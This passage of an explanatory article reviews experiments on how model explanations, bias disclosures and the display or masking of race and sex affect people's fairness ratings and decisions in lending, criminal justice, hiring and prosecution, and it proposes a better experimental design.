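Her probability of repaying on time is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or 43%, so the model predicts "late". For a man with the same details, sex would contribute +0.4, bringing the total to +0.5 and the probability to 62%, so the model would predict "complete". A difference of 0.8 between the sexes is realistic for this experiment. Goyal and colleagues took real loans and invented the borrowers' sexes so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid, which gives a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.81.

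On the screen, each contribution is a bar, blue if it favours repayment and red if it counts against it. The bars show that sex was a model input and that it counted against Ana, which a profile that only lists "Female" doesn't show. They don't show whether a lender ought to count sex, or whether this prediction is wrong. The screen doesn't show the result without sex, so a reader who wants to discount it has to subtract the −0.4 themselves, which leaves +0.1, a probability of 52% and a prediction of "complete".

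Explanations can also be incomplete. The loan model used 14 facts besides sex or college, and participants saw only five of them, so the bars they saw did not necessarily add up to the prediction.

### Four explanations of a reoffending prediction

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared four styles of explanation using the Broward County records. They trained a logistic regression on Black and white defendants' race, age, charge, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions. They then trained a second model on data they had processed to reduce racial bias. Being Black added 0.177 to the first model's total and subtracted 0.036 from the second's.

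Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whether people would notice the first model's general bias against Black defendants, and whether they would notice when a particular defendant's prediction would have been different if only their race had changed. A contribution of 0.177 can move a probability from 50% to only 54%, so it reverses only predictions that were already close. The researchers found 23 defendants, among about 1,000, whose predictions would have been reversed.

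| Style | What participants read | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | Plus and minus signs for the weight of each fact | The whole model |
| **Demographic** | The share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome | The whole model |
| **Sensitivity** | Which changes to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction | One prediction |
| **Case-based** | How many past defendants had the same details, and how many of them had the predicted outcome | One prediction |

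The 160 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each saw one model and one explanation style. They judged six defendants, including two whose predictions depended on race. For each defendant, they made a prediction, saw the software's prediction and explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the software had made its prediction fairly. They never revised their own predictions, so the experiment measured fairness ratings and not decisions.

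Participants rated the processed model as fairer than the original (p = 0.03). They also gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race than to those that didn't (p < 0.001). Sensitivity and case-based explanations widened this gap most, which suggests that explanations of a single prediction are better at exposing unfairness to a particular defendant. The evidence for a difference between explanation styles is modest (p = 0.07 overall, and p = 0.02 for sensitivity against influence).

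Only the sensitivity explanation gave race as the reason. Participants read, for instance, that the software would have predicted no reoffending if a defendant called Nolan had been white. "This is racial profiling and inaccurate in my opinion," one participant wrote about a similar case. People who saw case-based explanations had another reason to object. Predictions that depended on race were also the least certain, so the explanation often showed that barely half of the matching defendants had reoffended. One participant complained that the software had compared the defendant "to only 22 other identical individuals". Participants like this one may have objected to thin evidence without noticing any racial bias.

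Finding the general bias is a different task, and no explanation style was clearly best for it. Dodge and colleagues suggest explaining the whole model to evaluate it, and explaining single predictions to check individual cases. But their main finding about whole-model explanations is that these made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair, which could make a biased model harder to catch.

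The effect also depended on what people thought of race as an input. Although surveys have found general disapproval of using race, about a third of participants considered it fair or were neutral. These participants did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. A sensitivity explanation lowered ratings mainly among people who objected to using race. This finding is plausible but tentative, because each combination of model and explanation style had only about 20 people, and because the researchers measured these attitudes at the end, when six explanations might already have changed them.

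### People noticed the bias and accepted fewer women

Goyal and colleagues measured participants' fairness ratings and decisions separately. The 350 participants, all in the United States, each judged ten loan applicants with the help of a model's predictions, read a disclosure about the model, and then judged ten more. After each set, they rated the system's fairness across genders from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either each applicant's sex or college, with or without an explanation.

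Each set had five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its ratio of acceptance rates was

(2/5) / (3/5) = 0.67.

A ratio of 1 is demographic parity. Participants learned from the disclosure that this ratio should be at least 0.8 and that the model had failed the test. They could have reached a ratio of 1 by accepting just one more woman and otherwise following the model.

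The next table covers participants who saw the applicant's sex. The first row compares people with and without explanations before any disclosure. The other rows compare the same people before and after disclosure. A dagger marks a difference that was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| What changed | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
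| **Explanation added** | −0.89† | −13 points† | −4 points |
| **Bias disclosed, no explanation** | −0.29 | +6 points | 0 |
| **Bias disclosed, with explanation** | −0.01 | +8 points† | +2 points |

Explanations made people almost one point more critical of the model, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. But the explanations also made people less likely to accept women.

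Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. Ana's chart has four red bars and one blue one. A participant who agreed with a "late" prediction for a woman wrote that applicants like her "seem to have more negatives than positives", although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the bar for sex. Another accepted a prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay. Many participants wrote that they were ignoring gender, and those who mentioned it when judging women tended to answer "complete" or "neutral". On average, however, explanations moved participants' decisions closer to the model's predictions.

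The scoring may hide some people's doubts. The researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model, so a participant who distrusted a "late" prediction but didn't know what to predict instead counted as rejecting the woman.

Accepting fewer women also made decisions about four percentage points more accurate. In the invented data, women were less likely to repay, so a person who followed the red bar for sex was following a real pattern. Goyal and colleagues call these decisions less fair because they use demographic parity as their standard. American law also prohibits lenders from considering sex, even if it predicts repayment. The experiment can't show whether people would follow an explanation as readily if the pattern behind it were false.

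### When a women's college stands in for sex

The other participants saw each applicant's college instead of their sex. The model had learned to count women's colleges against applicants, which made the college a proxy for sex. Under the formal definition in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), an explanation is a factor in proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected feature but everyone it applies to shares that feature. "She attended a women's college" meets this definition if all of that college's applicants are women. People need background knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply to recognise the problem.

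After the first ten applicants, all these participants read that the model had accepted too few women. Half also saw a chart linking each college to women or men. The rest read a general warning about proxies, with the example of a hiring system that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

| What changed | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation added** | +0.11 | −7 points† | 0 |
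| **Bias disclosed, no explanation** | −0.21 | +3 points | +1 point |
| **Bias and link to sex disclosed, no explanation** | −0.42† | +8 points | +1 point |
| **Bias disclosed, with explanation** | −0.43† | +7 points† | 0 |
| **Bias and link to sex disclosed, with explanation** | −0.66† | +10 points† | −3 points |

An explanation by itself had no detectable effect on fairness ratings, but it reduced acceptance of women. Some participants who saw explanations came to judge the colleges in line with the model. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Participants who saw no explanation relied on their own ideas of which colleges were prestigious.

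Without explanations, ratings fell significantly only after people learned about both the bias and the colleges' link to sex. With explanations, learning about the bias was enough, perhaps because participants could see how heavily the college counted and guess why. The difference between the two disclosures is uncertain, however. Without explanations, ratings fell by 0.21 after people learned about the bias alone and by 0.42 after they learned about both. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors.

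People's reasons for disagreeing with the model provide better evidence. Among participants shown explanations, the share who cited unfairness rose by 22 points after both disclosures but by only 3 points after the bias disclosure alone, a gap of more than three standard errors. People seem to need to be told about the link to sex before they cite unfairness as their reason for disagreeing. One participant who had read only the bias disclosure thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

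When people had explanations, disclosure improved their decisions as well as their ratings. The ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.10 after the bias disclosure and by 0.16 after both disclosures. But adding explanations had lowered the ratio by 0.10, so much of this gain reversed that drop. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had an explanation and both disclosures with people who had no explanation or disclosure. The first group's fairness ratings were 0.46 points lower, while its ratio was only 0.03 higher (95% interval −0.04 to +0.10). Among participants who saw sex directly, the differences were −1.01 and +0.01.

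All participants received some disclosure between the two sets, so no group simply judged ten more applicants. They had also just answered a question about whether the system was fair across genders. That question, or practice, could explain part of the change. The acceptance figures are also weak evidence that disclosure works only with explanations. After both disclosures, acceptance of women rose by 8 points without explanations and by 10 points with them. Only the second rise was statistically significant, but that group was larger, with 69 people against 48.

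### More overrides without better judgement

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) kept a model's recommendations the same and changed only the reasons people saw. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. The model's recommendations were right for eight people and wrong for six. All six errors followed a stereotype, as the model called three female professors teachers and three male teachers professors.

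The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", or highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies. The researchers had matched the models so that both gave the same 14 answers.

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted as the reasons for the AI's recommendations rated its fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw job-related words highlighted. The recommendations were identical, so the difference came from the highlighted words. One of the three questions behind the rating asked whether it was fair for the AI to consider those words, so the rating partly measures approval of their use. The researchers didn't collect fairness ratings from participants who saw no explanations, so it is unclear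 whether highlighting gendered words lowered ratings, highlighting job-related words raised them, or both.

People with gendered highlights also overrode the AI more often than people with job-related ones. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary of the research, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. But the extra overrides did not reliably correct the AI's mistakes. Accuracy was 58.0% with gendered highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 59.5% with no explanation. If each group had 200 people, the 95% interval for the difference between gendered highlights and no explanation runs from −4.2 to +1.2 points, so any improvement over no explanation was probably small.

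Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overrode it 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. When the highlights were gendered, participants who gave lower ratings overrode both wrong and right recommendations more often, by about the same amount. Fairness ratings therefore predicted how often people rejected the AI's advice, but not how well they distinguished wrong advice from right.

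De-Arteaga told Gallaga that explanations don't lead people to better or fairer decisions. The results fit the claim about better decisions, but the claim about fairer ones depends on what "fairer" means. Without explanations, participants wrongly classified 41.3% of the female professors and 21.9% of the male professors as teachers. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7. Highlighting job-related words widened it, even though it made the AI look fairer.

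The gap can shrink without people judging any better. Suppose an AI labels 100 female professors and 100 female teachers as teachers, and people override it for half of each group. If gendered highlights prompt them to override it for 60 of each group, ten more professors get the right label and ten more teachers get the wrong one, so accuracy stays the same. Someone who cares mainly about equal error rates would call this an improvement, but someone who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes would not.

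Explanations that revealed the use of gender therefore led to more favourable decisions about women in Schoeffer's study, but to less favourable ones in the loan experiment. This may be because the explanations had different contents. Schoeffer's gendered version highlighted almost nothing that could justify a recommendation, so people had good reason to distrust all of it. The loan explanations listed sex beside ordinary facts such as employment, which gave people other grounds for agreeing with the model. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, and neither team varied how much of the explanation concerned gender.

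### Why seeing unfairness often doesn't lead to correcting it

A person who recognises bias still has to decide which predictions to change and by how much. Participants in the loan experiment found this hard even after both disclosures. Some said that the model was unfair to women's colleges but still answered "neutral" or agreed with it. Others struggled to remember which colleges were women's colleges. Some deferred to the system, including one who wrote, "If the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

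Professional experience does not seem to stop people from following a discriminatory system, even when they can see how it used gender and nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. One AI system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Its users saw how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its advice as often as other participants followed a system that ignored gender and nationality.

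These professionals may have noticed the bias and judged it worth accepting. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well at a task or repaid more money, so they had a financial reason to follow any system that seemed to predict performance. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

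People can reduce a model's bias without being told how it works. In every version of the loan experiment, people's decisions were closer to demographic parity than the model's own predictions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a similar result for recruiting. On a measure where higher scores mean more equal treatment of women and men, AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates people selected from those recommendations scored 0.791. People who searched for candidates by hand scored 0.813. An explanation is therefore useful only if it helps people reduce bias more than they would without it.

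Telling people about possible bias at the time of each decision might help. Goyal's participants read about the bias once and then had to remember it across ten applicants, whereas the parole interface tested by Daish and colleagues displays possible ethnic bias beside each recommendation.

### A profile that shows race but not the rule

Correll and colleagues tested a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. It used only race and sex, predicting that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Participants saw eight candidates' profiles, which listed race and sex along with facts such as grades and family income. For each candidate, they saw the model's prediction and made their own.

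The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions. The basic version gave the profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. The second added figures on the model's accuracy. The third also included charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The model's 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

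| | Basic version | With accuracy figures | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| **Rating of fairness across race, from 1 to 7** | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Irrelevant detail also affected people's predictions. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the basic version raised a problem with race or sex. But only three participants in the whole experiment showed even a partial understanding of what drove the predictions, and two of them named race and family income. Another participant wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias".

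The rule sounds obvious once stated, but eight profiles make it surprisingly hard to find. Suppose that two of the eight candidates are Black men, so the model fails those two and passes the other six. There are 28 ways to pick two people from eight, so the chance that these two also have the lowest grades is 1 in 28, and the chance that they have either the lowest or the highest is 1 in 14. If the profile lists ten such facts, all unrelated to race and to one another, the probability that at least one of them separates the two men from everyone else is

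1 − (13/14)^10 = 0.52.

A participant would then have about an even chance of finding a rule that fits every prediction without using race. In real data, race is related to income and grades, so such misleading rules would be even more common. A sensitivity explanation like the one Dodge and colleagues used would have avoided this problem by telling participants that a candidate would have passed if he had been white.

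Displaying race therefore does little to help people discover that a model uses it, because they must still compare several profiles, remember the predictions and rule out other explanations. It also doesn't make everyone assume that the model is biased, since some participants saw race in every profile and still called the model fair. But every version of the experiment showed race, so we can't tell whether hiding it would have raised or lowered the ratings.

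The sample was also small. Judging from the published averages and test result, individual ratings of racial fairness had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.7 for the 0.9-point difference between the basic and fullest versions. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but this was one of four questions about fairness, and the versions did not differ significantly on gender bias, overall bias or ethics. Multiplying the p-value by four to correct for the number of questions gives 0.14. There is stronger evidence that irrelevant detail made people agree more with a discriminatory model (p = 0.0025) than that it made the model seem fairer.

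## What should an interface show to someone judging an algorithm's fairness?

The best display depends on the user's task. An auditor looking for unfair patterns needs data on race, sex and age, but doesn't have to see them while judging individual cases. A prosecutor or judge could make a first decision without knowing the person's race, although field tests of hiding race have not yet shown a clear benefit. Showing the data as text or as a chart may affect whether members of the public approve or reject an input. Nobody seems to have compared the main options in one experiment.

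### How an auditor finds similar people

To check individual fairness, an auditor needs a *similarity function*, a rule that calculates how alike two people are from their details. The auditor lists the pairs that the function rates as highly similar and looks for those with different outcomes. The details the function compares determine which pairs the auditor sees.

In an invented example, a model labels four defendants as high-risk or low-risk. A is 20 years old with three earlier arrests and a high-risk label. B is 45 with three arrests and a low-risk label, C is 22 with four arrests and a low-risk label, and D is 47 with four arrests and a high-risk label. One similarity function uses only the difference in arrests, and another adds a tenth of the difference in age. Both count two defendants as highly similar if the total is 1.5 or less. Ten people then vote on each pair of defendants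 with different labels.

| Pair | Distance by arrests | Distance by arrests and age | "Fair" votes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A high, B low** | 0 | 2.5 | 7 |
| **A high, C low** | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| **D high, B low** | 1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| **D high, C low** | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Nguyen and colleagues add one to a function's "badness" for each "fair" vote on a highly similar pair. The function that uses only arrests selects all four pairs and gets 16 "fair" votes out of 40 (40%). The function with age selects two pairs and gets 7 out of 20 (35%), so it looks better by both count and percentage.

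Including age removed the first pair from the list, where most people accepted a higher label for the younger man. It also removed the last pair, where eight out of ten people objected to a higher label for the older man. Badness doesn't count that loss because it covers only pairs that the function rates as similar. A function that rated no two people as similar would have a perfect badness of zero, but an auditor using it would never find anything. A fuller test would also collect votes on pairs outside the list and count the "unfair" ones as misses.

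The Maryland experiment compared displays rather than similarity functions, since every participant judged the same 14 pairs.

### Why compare people on age and sex but not race?

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similarity function that uses age and sex but ignores race. They would have taken a significant rise in "fair" votes as a reason to leave out the feature that caused it, but no feature caused one. The votes therefore give no more reason to exclude race than to exclude sex. The recommendation to treat them differently comes from law and moral argument.

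| Feature | Legal argument | Other arguments | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | Courts are most lenient about classifying people by age | Younger people are more often violent, and some judges are more lenient towards them | Include |
| **Sex** | Courts apply an intermediate test | Men are more often violent | Include |
| **Race** | Courts apply the strictest test | Links between race and violence may result from past discrimination | Leave out |

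Their main argument about race concerns two defendants who differ only in race. If a model labels the Black defendant high-risk and the white defendant low-risk, a function that ignores race gives the pair a distance of zero, so the auditor is sure to see it. A function that counts race might treat the two as too different to compare. This is a good reason to leave race out, but the same argument applies to a man and a woman with the same record. The researchers reply that different scores for men and women are not necessarily unfair. That is a moral judgement, and they assume without testing that almost everyone would see race differently. They could test this by showing people pairs that differ only in race, only in sex or only in age.

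The legal argument is also indirect. Equal-protection law limits when a government may treat people differently because of their group. An auditor who compares a man's score with a woman's doesn't treat either worse. Courts are more tolerant of distinctions by age and sex than by race, which may help to defend a model that uses age or sex, but that doesn't mean an audit should overlook the differences they produce.

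One argument for including age concerns convictions near the age of adulthood. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that juveniles have no constitutional right to a jury trial, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that juvenile courts could accept an accomplice's testimony without corroboration. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old could therefore end up with different records for the same conduct, and a function based on records might fail to match them. Including age can't solve this problem if the function adds up differences, because adding another difference can't reduce the distance between two people. With a fixed cut-off, adding any feature to such a function can't lengthen the auditor's list and may shorten it. The function would need to count juvenile and adult convictions differently.

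The null result for sex does not justify including it in the function either. The estimate was imprecise, and even a precise estimate of zero would be a reason to leave sex out. If people thought that a difference in sex made two defendants less alike, they should have found the labels more acceptable after learning that the high-risk defendant was a man and the low-risk one a woman. If their votes didn't change, they probably considered sex irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a clear rise in "fair" votes when age was shown could have been a reason to include age, although the researchers' rule would have excluded it.

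An audit can still use race when the similarity function leaves it out. Suppose an auditor finds 200 pairs, each with one Black and one white defendant, in which the two received different labels, and the Black defendant has the high-risk label in 130 of them. If race made no difference, we would expect about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1, provided that each defendant appears only once and that neither group tends to have the worse record within pairs. The excess of 30 is more than four standard deviations. No single pair would reveal this pattern, even if the screen displayed race.

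### Parole decisions with a chart of the AI's bias

A person deciding a case needs a display that improves the decision, and a display that lowers their rating of the algorithm does not necessarily do that. Daish and colleagues tested whether a chart of an AI system's ethnic bias made parole decisions fairer. Their 48 US participants included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a bias chart. A dotted line on the chart showed the size and direction of the system's overall bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it.

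The researchers simulated the recommendations so that exactly half were right in every group, and they used random numbers for the figures in the bias charts. Neither the recommendations nor the charts could help participants predict who would reoffend.

The fairness measure in the next table is the gap between a participant's accuracy for one group and for the other, regardless of which is higher. The chance row gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

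| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions per person** | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| **Accuracy** | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| **Gap between Black and white candidates** | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| **Gap between men and women** | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| **Gap expected by chance** | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| **Usability score out of 100** | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

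Daish and colleagues conclude that the bias charts made people's decisions fairer. But their measure counts random mistakes as bias. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates might, without any prejudice, get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points in accuracy. Random mistakes produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions, so the expected gap is 26.7 points with four candidates per group but 13.7 with sixteen.

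The reported gaps are no larger than we would expect by chance, so the number of decisions could explain the entire improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' earlier simulation, which found that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference. The charts described only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank about as much. We would expect this if the number of decisions were the cause, though awareness of one bias might also have made people careful about the other.

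Another reported benefit was more accurate denials of parole. On average, 45% of denials were correct when people worked alone, 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. The 45% is strange alongside 60% accuracy. Half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who denied parole at least once and was right in more than half of their decisions must also have been right in more than half of their denials. People who denied nobody may have been counted as 0% correct, which would happen most often with only eight decisions.

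The researchers could check the fairness result with their existing data by randomly shuffling the race labels among each person's cases and recalculating the gaps. If the shuffled gaps fell by as much as the real ones, the result would not be evidence that the charts made decisions fairer. The charts' downside is clearer, since usability fell by 7.6 points compared with advice alone. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias about 65% of the time and its direction about 60%.

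### Hiding race from prosecutors

Another option is to hide race from the official who makes the decision. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe what they call the first test of this in criminal justice decisions. Software masked police reports at a large American district attorney's office, replacing names, races, hair and eye colours, and locations with placeholders such as "[Victim 1]". Sex and age stayed visible. A prosecutor recorded a likely decision from the masked report, then reviewed the full file a day or two later and had to explain any change.

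| Suspects | Charged after a masked first review | Charged without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 52% | 56% |
| **White** | 55% | 49% |
| **Hispanic** | 68% | 51% |
| **All** | 57% | 52% |

After adjusting for differences between cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that masking had no significant effect overall or for any racial group. They had found little evidence of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions, so there may have been little for masking to correct. But only about 400 cases had a masked review. The charging rate for Black suspects was 3 percentage points lower than for white suspects with masking, and 7 points higher without it. The 95% interval for that 10-point change runs from about −23 to +3, so masking could have had no effect or a large one in Black suspects' favour. The comparison wasn't fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors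 could skip the masked review.

The two reviews led to different decisions in 144 of 416 cases. Prosecutors dropped 95 cases that they had first expected to charge, and charged 49 that they had expected to dismiss. These changes don't measure the effect of revealing race, since prosecutors also saw photographs, video and new reports in the second review. The researchers suggest that prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did, or that masking made suspects seem less like people.

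Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a masked report. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) examined how well masking hides race in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Their software masked reports in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. They had a language model rate clues to race in a separate set of 1,445 police reports. They then measured how often those ratings would rank a non-white arrestee's report above a white arrestee's from the same county.

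| Information left in the report | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| **Everything** | 0.82 |
| **What state law allows** | 0.70 |
| **What remains after also masking places, hair and eye colour** | 0.63 |
| **Only basics such as the county and alleged offence** | 0.53 |

The extra masking removed 43% of the racial information that the law leaves in place beyond the basics ((0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529)). Experienced prosecutors may be better or worse than a language model at guessing race. Either way, an address can still give a fairly good indication of race when the interface hides the word "Black".

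Hiding race can also cause harm. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors who can't see race may assume that every suspect belongs to a disadvantaged group and treat them all more harshly. Poggio (2025) reports in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a mitigating factor, because police stop Black and brown people more often. Prosecutors can't do this in a masked review. District attorneys also told researchers that cases with masked reviews took about 20% longer.

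Masking can reduce only the disparity that arises at the decision it covers. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that *Race and Class*, an experiment that randomly varied the suspect's race in cases shown to prosecutors, found no racial bias in charging. In *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, Baron, Goldstein and Ryan found that investigators removed Black and white children from their homes at similar rates once an investigation had begun. Black children were over-represented in foster care mainly because they were more likely to be investigated, and hiding race at the removal stage can't change that.

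Better evidence on prosecutors should come soon. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently finished a randomised trial of race-blind charging, but they did not report its results.

### Asking the public with text or a chart

Members of the public usually give an opinion on a policy rather than decide a case. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 people in the United States which facts an algorithm should use to predict reoffending or loan repayment. Some saw the data summarised in text and others saw a scatterplot, a chart with one dot per person. The researchers also varied whether the display separated people who had reoffended or failed to repay from those who had not. They excluded five participants who got both questions about the instructions wrong,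 leaving 75 for the analysis.

Overall, participants were more likely to approve an input when they saw text instead of a scatterplot. But text lowered approval of age and raised approval of facts specific to the task, such as earlier convictions or the size of the loan. The published regression gives these effects as changes in odds. For age in the loan task, the odds of approval with text were 0.44 (e^−0.82) times the odds with a scatterplot. The next table shows what these effects would mean if 50% of people approved each input after seeing a scatterplot.

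| Input | Approval with text, loans | Approval with text, reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| **Age** | 31% | 48% |
| **Loan size or earlier convictions** | 68% | 82% |

Approval of using age therefore fell mostly in the loan task, although the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant. All four figures are rough because some versions had fewer than 20 participants. Age was also the only demographic input. Participants could view ages separately by race or sex but did not vote on using either as an input, so the study doesn't show whether a chart would change the strong public opposition to using race.

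Some of the effect probably came from confusion. People who saw scatterplots separated by outcome were the least confident, and one said the graphs were "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". Organisers who used only one format in a public consultation could therefore mistake a reaction to the format for a moral view. They could guard against this by randomly giving people text or a chart and reporting both results. The mix of participants also matters, because women gave the inputs an average fairness rating of 53 out of 100 and men gave them 65.

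### Five display options

| Option | Evidence | Likely harm | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide the feature** | Masking race did not clearly change charging decisions | People can't allow for biased arrests, and proxies may still reveal race | A randomised trial in an office with a known racial gap |
| **Always show it** | Race labels had no detectable effect on fairness votes and tiny effects on predictions | People may treat groups differently, or wrongly assume that the model used the feature | A large experiment that also varies which group comes out worse |
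| **Show it after a first judgement** | Prosecutors changed 35% of decisions after the full review, which added much more than race | Reviews take longer, and people may defend their first answer | A second review that adds only race |
| **Show group-level results** | Disclosing a loan model's bias raised acceptance of women when people also had explanations, but the parole result may be due to chance | People may misapply a group average to one case | A display of real error rates with the same number of cases in each version |
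| **Name proxies** | More people cited unfairness when they learned which colleges were women's colleges | People may dismiss a fact that is relevant for other reasons | A test using cases where the proxy did and did not change the result |

It makes sense for an auditor to combine several of these. The auditor could judge pairs with race hidden, record an answer, and then see race, the model's inputs, known proxies and the totals for each group. The first answers would show which differences the auditor considers unfair regardless of race, and the totals would show whether those differences mostly hurt one group.

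Judges and auditors need different group-level figures. A judge needs to know how often people with the defendant's score are arrested again in each group, and how far those arrests reflect policing. In the earlier example of twenty defendants, a judge who saw only the false positive rates might discount a high score for someone in group A, although that score was as reliable as one in group B. An auditor needs the error rates as well, because they show which group bears more of the tool's mistakes.

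Showing race after a first judgement also gives courts and prosecutors a record of whether the decision changed. California requires prosecutors to document any difference between the masked decision and the final one. An auditor can then compare how often prosecutors move from "dismiss" to "charge" for Black and white suspects with similar new evidence. This would take many cases, because the first pilot had only 49 such changes.

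### An experiment that would separate the effects

A better experiment would randomly assign three things independently: whether participants see race, which defendant is Black, and whether the model uses race.

Each participant would judge 12 pairs of defendants with closely matching records, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk. In a random half of each participant's pairs, the high-risk defendant would be Black and the low-risk defendant white. The races would be reversed in the other half, so race would be unrelated to the records. The researchers would train one model with race and one without it, and use only pairs for which both models gave the same labels whichever defendant was Black. They could then truthfully tell half the participants that the model used race and the other half that it did not, while everyone judged the same labels.

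Let F be the share of "fair" votes. The effect of showing race on the difference between the two group orders is

[F(shown, Black high) − F(shown, white high)] − [F(hidden, Black high) − F(hidden, white high)].

The second bracket should be close to zero, because participants can't respond to a race they can't see. If it isn't, something else in the profile has probably revealed race. The formula would detect opposite reactions that cancel out in an overall average.

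A study with about 420 people who see race and 420 who don't would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in either the average vote or the difference between group orders, assuming two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. Telling half of each group that the model uses race would require no extra people for these comparisons. But testing whether telling them changes how showing race affects the difference between group orders would mean comparing four groups of 210, which could reliably detect only a change of about ten points. The study would need more people if participants varied widely in how they reacted to race.

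To test the effect of showing race after a first judgement, another 420 people would vote without being shown race, then see it and vote again. A further 420 would also vote twice, but would see only an irrelevant detail, such as a case number, before their second vote. Comparing these groups would separate the effect of learning race from the effect of being asked again. The prosecutors' two-stage review could not separate the two.

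Some participants should rate fairness and others should predict whether each defendant will be arrested again, because rating fairness first could influence the predictions. At the end, all participants could say whether a model should use race.

This design changes race while keeping the rest of the profile the same. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) argues that researchers can also study a well-defined effect in which other details, such as prior record or place of arrest, change along with race. That effect would be more useful for comparing how officials treat the Black and white people who actually come before them. But a designer can only add or remove a race label, not change anyone's record, so an experiment on displays should hold the record constant.

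Testing a display for auditors would also require cases with a known fault, because a vote on fairness has no correct answer. The researchers could add a separate set of pairs, including some in which the model would reverse a label if only the defendant's race changed. They could then count how many of these an auditor found with each display, and how many sound predictions the auditor wrongly flagged.
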